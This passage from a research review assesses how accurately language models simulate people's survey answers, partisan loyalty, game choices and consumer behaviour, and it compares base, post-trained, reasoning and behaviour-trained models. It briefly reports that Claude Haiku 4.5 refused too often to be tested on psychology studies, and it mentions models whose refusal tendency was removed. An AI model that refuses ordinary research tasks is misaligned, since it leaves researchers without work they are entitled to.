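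Five questions are also very few, and one of them, the statement that those people don't know enough, accounts for about half of GPT-5.1's total increase. People's agreement with that statement didn't change. On the 47 policy questions, GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people only 26% of the time, so its errors seem to be mainly about hostility. The results for Claude, Llama and DeepSeek are less certain because they come from only 100 simulated respondents each.

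The biggest difference between the people and the models is that the people met. A participant who talks for hours with a likeable member of the other party may become less hostile without changing any beliefs about immigration. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, told Stanford News that participants "began to see one another as human beings". The simulated voters only read briefings with the arguments on each side, and people who did only that might also have become more hostile. When Wali and Tayyab added comments from other simulated participants, GPT-5.1's rise shrank from 0.50 to 0.17, but Gemini's fall became far too large. To know which model was closest, we would need a group of people who only read the briefings at home.

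### When loyalty overrides a person's own view

Predicting what a group usually thinks is different from predicting when a member will give up their own opinion for the group. A model may correctly predict that most Republicans oppose a carbon tax. But suppose a Republican quietly supports one, and the party's leaders then campaign against it. To predict whether this person will change sides, the model needs information about how much they care about the issue and the party, and whether anyone has just reminded them of the party.

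Psychologists study this as motivated reasoning, in which people process information to reach a conclusion they want. In one experiment, participants read arguments about oil drilling and a law for young immigrants. They followed their party's position only when they had learned that the parties were far apart on the issue. In another, expecting to have to justify their party affiliation made participants agree more with their party about an energy law.

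Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four such studies with ten models. They checked whether a model's average opinion rose and fell across the experimental conditions as people's had. The highest correlation in any study was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini, which did much worse in two of the other studies. Only three models answered often enough to be tested on all four studies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused too often to be tested on any.

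In the main tests, the prompt didn't give the model a party, so a reminder of party loyalty couldn't be expected to do much. The results are therefore weak evidence that models understate loyalty. Pate and colleagues added demographic descriptions in one further test, and the models still didn't behave like people. However, that test used a study about fracking and carbon nanotubes, in which politicised science mattered more than the positions of party leaders. The paper also cites work by Dash and colleagues, who gave models identities and found humanlike motivated reasoning. It remains unclear whether models understate or exaggerate loyalty when simulating people who have a party.

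The models in the same paper did not show a human pattern of group loyalty, and a less prominent result counts against the idea that they are especially reflective. In two of the studies, respondents also rated how strong the arguments on each side were. Someone who thinks carefully should favour a policy more when the arguments for it seem stronger. Across conditions, the correlations between people's average opinions and their ratings of the arguments were 0.79 and 0.90. The correlations for o3-mini, a reasoning model, were 0.67 and 0.66, and no other model matched people either.

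### When models err in each direction

Under-dispersion can explain both kinds of error. Suppose 65% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats support a policy. A model that gives everyone their party's most common answer will predict 100% and 0%, turning a difference of 30 points into one of 100. This mistake doesn't require any assumption about loyalty. The parties' most common answers differ in this way on votes and divisive issues, where models most clearly exaggerate.

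Suppose party members rate the other side's morality, and 10% answer "the same", 50% "somewhat worse" and 40% "a lot worse". Scored 0, 1 and 2, these answers average 1.3. A model that always gives the most common answer will predict 1, understating hostility because it leaves out the 40% who answered "a lot worse". GPT-4o's trait ratings fit this description, since Kang and colleagues found that they were rarely extreme.

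Models tend to understate loyalty when the prompt omits the person's party or mentions it as one detail among many, and they show more loyalty when the prompt repeats the party or spells out what its members believe. The understated results come mostly from base models and the exaggerated ones from assistants, but the prompts and questions also differed, so these studies can't show that assistant training causes the exaggeration. Predictions of how loyalty changes are even less reliable. GPT-5.1's and Gemini's answers to the same five statements moved in opposite directions after both models received the same briefings.

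Even a model that reproduced partisan survey answers perfectly might overestimate loyalty in everyday life. People sometimes show support for their party by giving answers they don't believe, and someone who tells a pollster that the other party's supporters can't think clearly may still get along well with neighbors who support that party.

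## Do assistant training and step-by-step reasoning cause the errors?

A language model could mispredict people because of its pretraining text, the post-training that made it an assistant, or the reasoning it writes before it answers. Researchers can partly separate these causes by comparing an assistant with its base model to see what post-training changed, and by switching a reasoning mode on and off to see what reasoning changes. The pretraining text is the hardest cause to test, because researchers would have to train a large model twice on different text.

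### What people write and what they leave out

People who write a lot are not typical of the public, and developers narrow the selection further. OpenAI filtered GPT-3's web training data with a program that scored pages higher if they resembled Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users had linked to. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this kind of filter and tried it on articles from US high school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated or more urban areas tended to score higher.

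The experiment shows that a filter can favour some writers, but not how this affects a model's predictions. A model can still learn about poorer people from what others write about them. Measuring the filter's effect would require training otherwise identical models with and without it and comparing their predictions for rich and poor respondents.

The errors probably also arise partly from what people leave out when they write, though this is conjecture. Most non-deliberative behaviour is too dull to write down. A novelist won't describe forty videos that a character scrolled past, and people rarely post reviews of things they almost bought. If text records actions much more often than inaction, that could explain why models predicted too many likes and purchases on Kuaishou.

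Text also contains the reasons people give for what they did, which may be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an outsider would.

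If those shoppers had written reviews, a model trained on the reviews would have learned to explain the choice by the quality of the stockings. It could predict the next review well but miss the effect of position. This link between written reasons and bad predictions is plausible but untested. Stated reasons can still be useful, since the women's own reasons helped Pandey and Jajoo predict their sunscreen ratings.

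### Errors that sixteen models share

Some indirect evidence about text comes from the strongest models of late 2026. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, had sixteen models from six developers estimate what share of a population would choose each answer to 961 survey questions. They expressed each model's accuracy as a number of respondents:

r = V / G

G is the model's average squared error, and V is the average variance of one random person's answer. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, V is 0.48. A model with a squared error of 0.02 would be worth 24 respondents, because asking 24 random people would give an equally accurate estimate on average. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23 respondents, and GPT-6 Astra was worth 21. Predicting equal shares for every option was worth 4.

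Different models tend to make the same errors, which suggests that the errors don't come mainly from quirks in how each developer post-trains its models. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Averaging the models should cancel many of the errors that differ between developers, but all sixteen models combined were worth only 25 respondents. Bang and colleagues suggest that the models draw on largely the same public record and lack the same information. The best model was also worth only 13 to 17 respondents on surveys of populations that are underrepresented online, such as those in Africa and Latin America.

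Both findings are consistent with the text causing the errors, but neither proves it. Developers also post-train their models in similar ways, which could produce similar errors. Each survey questioned a limited number of people, so its results contain some random error, which makes all the models look wrong in the same direction.

### How post-training could change predictions

In theory, the common methods of training a model on human feedback change its probabilities in a simple way. If p₀ is the base model's probability for an answer and R is the score that graders would give the answer, the new probability p is proportional to

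p₀ × e^(R/β)

The constant β sets how close the trained model must stay to the base model. Suppose a base model predicts that 60% of players will retaliate after a betrayal and 40% will forgive. If forgiving scores one point higher and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of forgiving by e², or about 7.4. The trained model then predicts that 83% will forgive, or 97% if β is 0.25.

The example assumes that what a model learns from graders' scores carries over to its predictions about other people. But graders score the assistant's own replies, so a model could learn to be forgiving without expecting everyone else to be. Experiments are needed to find out whether the learning carries over.

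### Predicting a person's next response

The largest such experiment is Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments, with each person's session written out as text. In one experiment, participants saw strings of letters such as "bunkpunk" and pressed E if the string was an English word and R if it wasn't. The model reads the instructions and everything the participant has done so far. The researchers then record p, the probability the model gives to the participant's actual next response, and calculate

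loss = −ln p

One participant mistakenly pressed R for "seaplane", which is a word. A model that gave this mistake a probability of 0.3 has a loss of 1.2, while a model that gave it 0.02 has a loss of 3.9. A model that gives mistakes a low probability therefore has a high loss whenever people make them.

Binz and colleagues compared base models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. On average, loss was 0.11 standard deviations higher (d = 0.11) for instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow users' requests, and 0.14 higher for reasoning models. These differences are small. If losses followed a bell curve, a d of 0.14 would mean that a loss picked at random from the reasoning model's results has about a 54% chance of being higher than one picked at random from the base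 model's.

The gap has grown over time. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so newer assistants don't necessarily predict people worse than older ones.

Post-trained models also tend to be more confident, which could by itself explain a higher loss. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A base model that predicts 60% and 40% has an average loss of 0.67, while a post-trained model that predicts 95% and 5% has a loss of 1.23. But both models give A the higher probability, so the top choice of each would be right 60% of the time. Binz and colleagues compared the models' top choices in experiments with a fixed set of options, and the post-trained models were right less often. Greater confidence therefore can't be the only cause of the higher loss, although it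 may still account for much of the difference.

An expectation that people are rational can't explain the whole gap either. The gap was largest in reasoning problems and experiments on language. In reasoning problems, post-training may well replace human shortcuts with correct answers. But many of the language experiments, such as those on which words people associate with each other, have no correct answer. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well in these experiments because they are models of human language in the first place.

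Binz and colleagues read the reasoning models' probabilities directly, so the models wrote no reasoning before each response. The d of 0.14 therefore measures only the effect of being trained to reason.

### When a game has a history

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) helps to show when post-training makes predictions worse. It compared 120 base models with post-trained models from the same developers on 10,050 decisions by people who bargained, negotiated prices, decided whether to trust a seller, or played repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The base model's predictions correlated more strongly with people's decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

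Asking the models to predict what a human would do, or telling them to play an emotional or a selfish person, didn't help the post-trained ones. The base models still won at least 94% of the comparisons in each of these versions.

The result reversed when the model had no earlier moves to read. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between gambles. The same reversal appeared within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4.

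Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches models to predict behaviour people approve of. On this account, first moves often follow the textbook solution, while later moves depend on revenge, reputation and mutual favours. Some evidence for this comes from the one-shot games, where post-trained models' predictions correlated at 0.41 with the theoretical solution, compared with 0.28 for base models, and people's choices were also fairly close to that solution.

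Another possible explanation for the reversal is that base models, which learn by continuing documents, are better at noticing a pattern in one player's earlier moves and extending it. Someone who has rejected four offers in a row will probably reject the next one, whatever the motive. If this explains base models' advantage, post-training has mainly made assistants worse at learning from a record of someone's habits, rather than made their predictions about people too favorable. Shapira and colleagues leave open which part of repeated play matters.

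### Predicting how a group will answer

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, seem to contradict Binz and colleagues. They combined 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests and opinion polls, with participants from more than 130 countries. They then gave 45 models a description of a group and had each model predict what share of the group would choose each option. The score is

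S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

P is the real distribution of answers, Q is the model's prediction, and U gives every option an equal share. TVD, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose people split 80 to 20 and a model predicts 62 to 38. The prediction is off by 18 points, and a prediction of 50 to 50 would be off by 30, so the score is 100 × (1 − 18/30) = 40. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people split evenly.)

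The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Ten models scored below zero, which is worse than predicting equal shares. Unlike in Psych-201, large post-trained models did better than their base models:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.27 | 23.76 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.90 | 19.80 |

Small models often showed the reverse, and the post-trained OLMo-2-7B scored −21.36.

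The benefit of post-training also depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (all answers are equally common). On questions where people agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is a split of roughly 76% to 24%. When people were more evenly divided, post-training made predictions worse.

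Hu and colleagues attribute this to the goals of the two kinds of training. Pretraining heavily penalizes a base model for giving almost no probability to something people often write, so the model learns to cover every common answer. An assistant can score well in its training by always giving one good answer. Their statistical analysis splits the effect of post-training into a gain of 6.46 points, probably from following the instructions better, and a loss of 1.74 points from less varied answers.

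Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models spread their answers almost evenly across the options, which automatically matches people's answers well when people are evenly divided and badly when they agree.

Even the five best models often scored below zero on questions about manipulativeness, belief in conspiracies and the funniness of jokes. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training discourages models from expressing such views. This explanation is plausible for manipulativeness and conspiracies but less so for jokes, which may just be hard to predict. The models also did worse on choices, such as gambles and moral dilemmas, than on ordinary opinion questions.

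### Why both results can be right

The studies asked for different kinds of prediction and measured them differently. SimBench took base models' predictions from their token probabilities but had post-trained models write out percentages, because each kind of model does best that way. This is a fair way to find the best available predictor, but it doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, since a base model might also do better if it could follow an instruction to write percentages.

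| Test | What the model predicts | Includes the person's earlier responses | Reading of answers | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binz and colleagues | One person's next response | Yes | Token probabilities | Base |
| Shapira and colleagues, later rounds | One player's next decision | Yes | Token probabilities | Base |
| Shapira and colleagues, first round | One player's first decision | No | Token probabilities | Post-trained |
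| Shapira and colleagues, one-shot games and gambles | Share choosing each option | No | Token probabilities | Post-trained |
| Hu and colleagues | Share choosing each option | No | Different for each type | Post-trained, if large |

The third column fits the conflicting results best. Base models predict better when they can read what the same person did earlier, and post-trained models predict better when they have only a description of the situation. The way of reading answers can't explain the whole conflict, because Shapira and colleagues found both results with the same method. The difference between individuals and groups can't either, because post-trained models also predicted individual first moves better. The pattern in the third column comes from a few studies and is not a tested explanation. Still, habits show up in a record of what someone has done, so an assistant may be the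 wrong kind of model for predicting them, even if it is the better choice for estimating a poll result.

### Reasoning before answering

If step-by-step reasoning made models expect too much deliberation, more reasoning should lower their scores. In SimBench it hardly mattered:

| Model | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Low to high reasoning effort | 27.77 | 28.99 |
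| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning mode off to on | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct answer to chain-of-thought | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct answer to chain-of-thought | 32.89 | 33.16 |

Hu and colleagues speculate that reasoning is too rational a method for predicting people who rely on rules of thumb. That could explain why reasoning didn't help, but two small falls and two small rises aren't evidence that it does harm. An average over 20 datasets could also hide opposite effects, for example if reasoning made predictions worse for gambles and better elsewhere.

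Survey studies have found similar results. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that Pew Research Center's simulated respondents matched real people about equally well at low, medium and high reasoning settings. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which simulated individual survey respondents, a reasoning mode raised the correlation between simulated and real answers by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, but didn't reliably change it for Ministral 3. The variance of Gemma 4's answers also rose from 83% to 93% of the human variance. Reasoning made each prediction between 3 and 21 times slower.

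In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, "fast" and "slow" refer to how many questions the model receives at once. In the slow version, GPT-5.4 received a description of the person and one question or small group of questions, starting afresh for each. In the fast version, it received the whole questionnaire together. The fast version took 3 seconds per simulated person instead of 20, and its average answers were about as accurate (off by 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.40). Survey researchers could therefore save money by using the fast version, but the result isn't evidence that models predict people better when they think less.

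### Ordering widgets and forecasting demand

Business experiments are a better test of whether reasoning makes predictions worse, because many have a best answer that people miss. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) had eleven models take part in nine published experiments on tasks such as ordering stock, bidding in auctions and forecasting demand. They then added "Explain your reasoning process first" to the prompts and measured how far the answers of LLaMA-70B, one of the stronger models, were from people's. The instruction brought its answers closer to people's in five experiments but not in the other four.

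In one of the five, the player runs a shop for 25 days and decides each morning how many widgets to stock. A widget costs $1 and sells for $2, daily demand is the sum of three dice, and the player throws away leftovers. One widget too many costs as much as one too few, so the best order is 10 or 11. People order more when they pay for the stock themselves than when customers finance it, which researchers attribute to mental accounting (treating money differently depending on where it comes from).

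| Who finances the stock | LLaMA-70B, original prompt | LLaMA-70B, told to reason |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| The customers | 7.9 | 9.5 |

Reasoning brought the average orders closer to people's orders and to the best order. It also shrank the difference between the two rows from about 1.3 widgets to 0.5, which removed most of the model's response to who was paying. The change helps a researcher interested in how much people order, but it may not help one studying mental accounting.

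In most of the experiments, the larger problem was that the model's answers varied too little, and reasoning did little to change that. Zhang and colleagues had another model read the written reasoning and found that answers tended to match people's less well when the reasoning justified repeating the same decision out of caution. People, by contrast, kept adjusting their orders after good and bad days, often without good reason.

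A forecasting experiment shows that models can also be less rational than people without any added reasoning. Participants predicted the next day's demand from past figures. In a stable market, the best strategy is to ignore forecasting errors. People corrected for 59% of each error and GPT-4 for 16%. In an unstable market, the best strategy is to correct for 94% of each error. People corrected for 89% and GPT-4 for 33%. GPT-4 came closer to the best strategy in the stable market because it reacted less than people to errors in general, not because it calculated better.

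These tests are limited because the models are old and Zhang and colleagues deliberately left built-in reasoning modes off. The original widget prompt already told the model to think twice before every order and allowed it 300 words, so the model may have reasoned in both conditions.

### Fifteen turns without a deal

Simulated people often interact, and small errors can add up over a long exchange. In *DIVERSITY WITHOUT FIDELITY*, Andric (2026) had five model-driven negotiators bargain over a regulation, such as limits on trading by banks or rules for cutting electricity in an emergency. The bargaining lasted up to 15 turns, and on each turn one negotiator could support or oppose a proposal, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave. If they reached no agreement, an authority decided.

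Only one of the 180 negotiations without a reasoning mode ended in agreement, and none of the 135 with a reasoning mode did. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-proposal on every turn. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning looked far more human than GPT-5.2 in the electricity scenario. Its negotiators softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same path, yet all 15 ended without a deal. A researcher who checked only whether the conversations were varied and lively would have missed this failure to reach agreement.

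Agreement became common when each negotiator kept short private notes on its own concessions, the others' concessions and the issues still open. With the notes, 141 of 180 negotiations ended in agreement. In follow-up tests, mostly with a Gemini model, neither giving the negotiators a ready-made summary of the concessions nor letting them think freely in private had this effect.

The study found that reasoning didn't cause this failure, since the negotiations also failed without it. But the study can't show that reasoning is harmless, because the baseline was one agreement in 180 runs, which left almost no room for reasoning to make things worse. Writing notes is also a form of deliberation, and it made the negotiators more willing to settle, probably too willing, since nearly all their deals were compromises.

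Andric didn't test people under the same rules, so we don't know how often they would have agreed. About a third of real US negotiations of this kind reach full consensus. The authority's power to decide may also have made it sensible to hold out. But simple programs that made concessions as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, so a deal was possible for anyone willing to concede first.

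### Is deliberation to blame?

Reasoning can also make models more like people. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), players face four buttons. One lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. Players press buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then say which one is different. People were right in about 61% of games, close to the 68% a perfect player would achieve. Extended reasoning made models much better at drawing conclusions from the evidence, and they weighed it more like people did. It helped less with choosing which button to press next, and people still did this better than nearly every model.

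This game differs from the gambles that Liu and colleagues studied in how close people come to the best answer. Suppose reasoning raises a model's prediction for the share of people who choose the best option from 70% to 95%. The error falls from 20 points to 5 if 90% of people actually choose it, but rises from 20 points to 45 if only 50% do. Many survey questions have no best answer for reasoning to move predictions towards, which may be why it changes them little.

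So step-by-step reasoning causes errors when a problem has a solution that people don't work out, but only if the model treats its own solution as a prediction of what they will do. The tired cook is a borderline case. A model that lists the reasons for cooking may conclude that the cook will cook, but it could just as easily list the late hour, the sofa and the pizza menu on the fridge, and reach the right prediction.

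Results for the newest models don't settle how often the harmful case occurs. In the ranking by Bang and colleagues, the most capable models predicted survey answers best, so better problem-solving hasn't made models worse at that task. But the ranking compares whole models, so it can't show what reasoning contributes. The clearest evidence that reasoning makes a model expect people to calculate more than they do still comes from tests of models from 2024 and earlier on gambles.

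## Can the errors be corrected?

Researchers have tried rewording the prompt, giving the model more information about each person, training it on records of human behaviour, and adjusting its predictions using data from a small sample of people. Each method reduces some errors and leaves others almost unchanged.

### Rewording the question

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested whether prompts can stop models from choosing socially approved answers. They used three models to simulate 5,441 respondents to the 2020 ANES and asked about subjects such as refugees, gay marriage and health insurance. On average, all three models leaned further towards the socially approved answer than the real respondents did.

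The researchers then changed the prompts. In one version, they asked what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think. In another, they told the model to value logic and evidence over emotion, and in a third, they asked for sincere answers and promised not to judge them. The table shows the average distance between simulated and real answers over nine questions, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1.

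| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Third person | 0.250 | 0.207 | 0.155 |
| Value logic | 0.263 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| Be sincere | 0.271 | 0.198 | 0.263 |

The third-person wording reduced the distance by about a fifth for two models and increased it for the other. Asking GPT-4.1-mini for logic or sincerity made its answers worse. Most of the other changes varied so much between questions that they may not hold for new ones. The socially approved answer was the more left-wing one on all nine questions, so the third-person wording may have reduced a political bias rather than a bias toward socially approved answers.

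In their study of post-training, Binz and colleagues found that adding personal details to the prompt barely affected predictions of individual responses. Before the record of the experiment, they put each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any available diagnoses and questionnaire answers. This changed the prediction of individual responses by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, depending on the model. The result was the same in studies of development, where age is known to matter.

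Yet when Chapala and colleagues removed the description of the person, GPT-4.1-mini's answers moved much further from the real distribution. Removing only party and ideology moved them about half as far. The two results are compatible, because knowing a person's party helps a lot in predicting their view of gun control but very little in predicting which button they will press in a word test. In the experiments, the model was also given the person's earlier responses, which may have made the added details redundant.

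### Two hours of interview

Richer information about each person helps more. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives, work and views. The participants also took a personality test, played five games for real money and answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers put each person's interview transcript into a prompt and had a model predict that person's answers.

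The 85% accuracy reported in the first version of the study was relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, which on the GSS was 79.5% after two weeks:

normalized accuracy = share of answers predicted correctly / share of answers the person repeats

The table shows results from the revised version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5. The figure for the most common answer is 59.3% divided by 79.5%.

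| Basis for the prediction | GSS answers correct | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | about 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 77% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 88% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Guessing the most common answer, without any information about the individual, is already about 75% accurate, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The interviews still improved accuracy meaningfully, whereas demographic facts hardly improved it.

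The study's correlations also need careful interpretation, because Park and colleagues calculated them across the questions each person answered. Suppose Ann and Ben rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 5. Ann answers 5, 3 and 1, and Ben answers 5, 2 and 1. A simulation that answers 5, 3 and 1 for everybody has a correlation of 1 with Ann's answers and 0.96 with Ben's. But because it gives them both the same answers, it can't show which of them agrees more with the second statement. Peng and colleagues, who calculated correlations across people, would count its correlation on that statement as zero.

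The personality test shows the same problem in real data. Simulations based on demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores across the five traits, but their average error was 0.65 points, the same as predicting the average score for everyone. Simulations based on interviews and surveys did better on both measures, with a correlation of 0.86 and an average error of 0.47 points.

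Richer information also made the simulated population more realistic in most respects:

| Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and surveys | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
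| Tilt towards the most profitable choice in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The last row shows no improvement in hyper-rationality. In the games, no simulation predicted individual choices better than the average choice did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. This is another example of the gap between intentions and behaviour, which a longer interview may not close. The researchers propose adding records of observed behaviour.

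These simulations had an easier task than Peng and colleagues' digital twins. The prompts with survey data included a person's other answers to the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues tested the twins on new studies about different subjects. The interviews also contained the answer to about one GSS question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Three of the authors have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people. Each participant received $60 for the interview and first round of surveys, so the method makes sense only if researchers reuse the data for many questions, since they could otherwise ask the person directly.

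### Training on what people did

If post-training teaches a model to favour good answers, training on ordinary human responses might teach it to predict worse ones. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on human responses. Their training data, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. During training, the model processed the whole record of a session, but only its predictions of the participant's responses counted towards the loss. The researchers left the original parameters unchanged and trained a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

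The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the responses of new participants in these experiments better than Llama did. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for specialized psychological models such as prospect theory. Llama's loss corresponds to giving the person's actual response a typical probability of 56%, and Centaur's to 64%.

Some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Centaur, which had trained on a game about spaceships, also predicted choices well in a version about magic carpets. It predicted people better than Llama did in logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. In the later study of post-training, Centaur's average gain on unseen tasks was d = 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. This is about twice the average harm from training models to reason (0.14), although the two figures come from different models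 and tasks. So post-training can make a model better at predicting people if the training rewards accurate predictions.

But Centaur did worse than GPT as a basis for digital twins when Peng and colleagues gave it their participants' 500 answers. They suggest that the older Llama model or the unfamiliar format may be the reason. Another possible reason is that each person in Psych-101 appears in only one experiment, so the training data contain no examples of how someone's behaviour in one task relates to their answers in another.

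Critics have also questioned what Centaur learned. Its developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about that reading. Someone who only wants predictions can ignore that dispute, but not the criticism that Centaur may rely on shortcuts. Other researchers found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they removed the task instructions or left only the list of earlier choices. A model that only continues a pattern of button presses would fail when the situation changes.

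*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested this criticism on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models trained on the same data. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants saw and were told with vague words, such as "a shape" for a small white triangle, the predictions became worse than guessing. So these models use the content of an experiment and don't just continue a pattern. However, the vague prompts were unlike anything in the training data, which may have contributed to the drop. It is also a little worrying that removing the instructions had so little effect, since people given different instructions would often behave differently.

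Oh and Gobet also found that predicting familiar experiments doesn't require a large model. With enough added parameters, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants. All fourteen of their trained models beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 new ones. Larger models transferred better, so a small behavioural model can replace a large one mainly on tasks that many people have already done.

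Training didn't remove hyper-rationality from predictions in the money games either. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the interviews and answers of other participants. Its accuracy on the GSS was 75.2%, the highest in the study. But in the games, it predicted nearly the same choice for everyone, and its predicted contributions were now too high instead of too low.

### Teaching a model to expect inaction

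Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniSimulator*, tried to correct the excess of likes and purchases that models had predicted on Kuaishou. They first tested whether built-in reasoning helped small models, and found that it made almost no difference. They then trained the models to reason in five steps:

1. Describe the user's stable traits.
2. Infer the user's current state, such as tiredness or a new interest.
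3. Compare that state with the video or product on the screen.
4. Decide whether the user is acting for a reason or more or less at random.
5. State the prediction.

A larger model wrote the example reasoning. The researchers kept only examples that ended with what the user actually did, which left 9,881 examples from 200 users who weren't in the test. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on the OmniBehavior test.

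| Version of Qwen3-8B | Overall score | F1 for actions on videos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 30.82 | 17.29 |
| Built-in reasoning | 30.77 | 17.13 |
| Trained on the outcomes alone | 31.62 | 18.52 |
| Trained on free-form reasoning | 34.34 | 23.55 |
| Trained on the five steps | 41.40 | 30.24 |

Before training, the model was barely better at predicting actions on videos than always answering "yes", which scores about 16%. After training, it predicted far fewer actions, and its overall score came close to that of much larger models but stayed well below the human annotators'. Predictions about baskets and purchases improved much less, from 26.89 to 28.78.

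The fourth step is the most relevant to non-deliberative behaviour, because it lets the model conclude that the user has no particular reason to act. When Chen and colleagues removed this step from the training of a smaller model, the score on yes-or-no predictions fell from 28.80 to 23.42. But removing any of the other steps also lowered the score, and removing the user's current state lowered it most, to 19.65. So the experiment doesn't show that allowing for random behaviour was the main reason for the improvement.

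The reasoning may not describe what went on in users' minds. For customer-service messages, the larger model saw the real message and then wrote reasoning that led to it, much as the shoppers in the stocking experiment explained their choices afterwards. The test also covers only one platform, and the training and test data come from the same three months, so nobody yet knows whether the trained model would work on another app or a year later.

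### When ordinary statistics does as well

A researcher with enough human answers to train a conventional machine-learning model may not need a language model. In the Taiwanese study by Ku and colleagues, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted 58.3% of voters' answers exactly, compared with 52.1% for the best language model. The random forest was trained on about 960 other voters' answers to the same questions. The language models were not given those individual answers, but their prompts included the overall share of voters who chose each option.

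The gap between the language models and the random forest depended strongly on the question. The language models averaged 67.2% and the random forest 66.3% on which party would best improve welfare, but 23.3% and 56.1% on where voters placed themselves between independence and unification with China. Ku and colleagues suspected that safety training might make models cautious about this sensitive subject, so they also tested versions whose tendency to refuse requests had been removed. Overall accuracy fell by 6.1 points for one model and 2.3 for another, and hardly changed for the third, so removing safety training is not a general remedy.

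Park and colleagues' results were similar. Decision trees trained on other participants' answers predicted 72.6% of GSS answers correctly, almost exactly as many as Claude Opus 5.5 did with interviews and surveys. The language model's advantage is that it can predict answers to a question before anyone has answered it.

### Correcting an average with a small human sample

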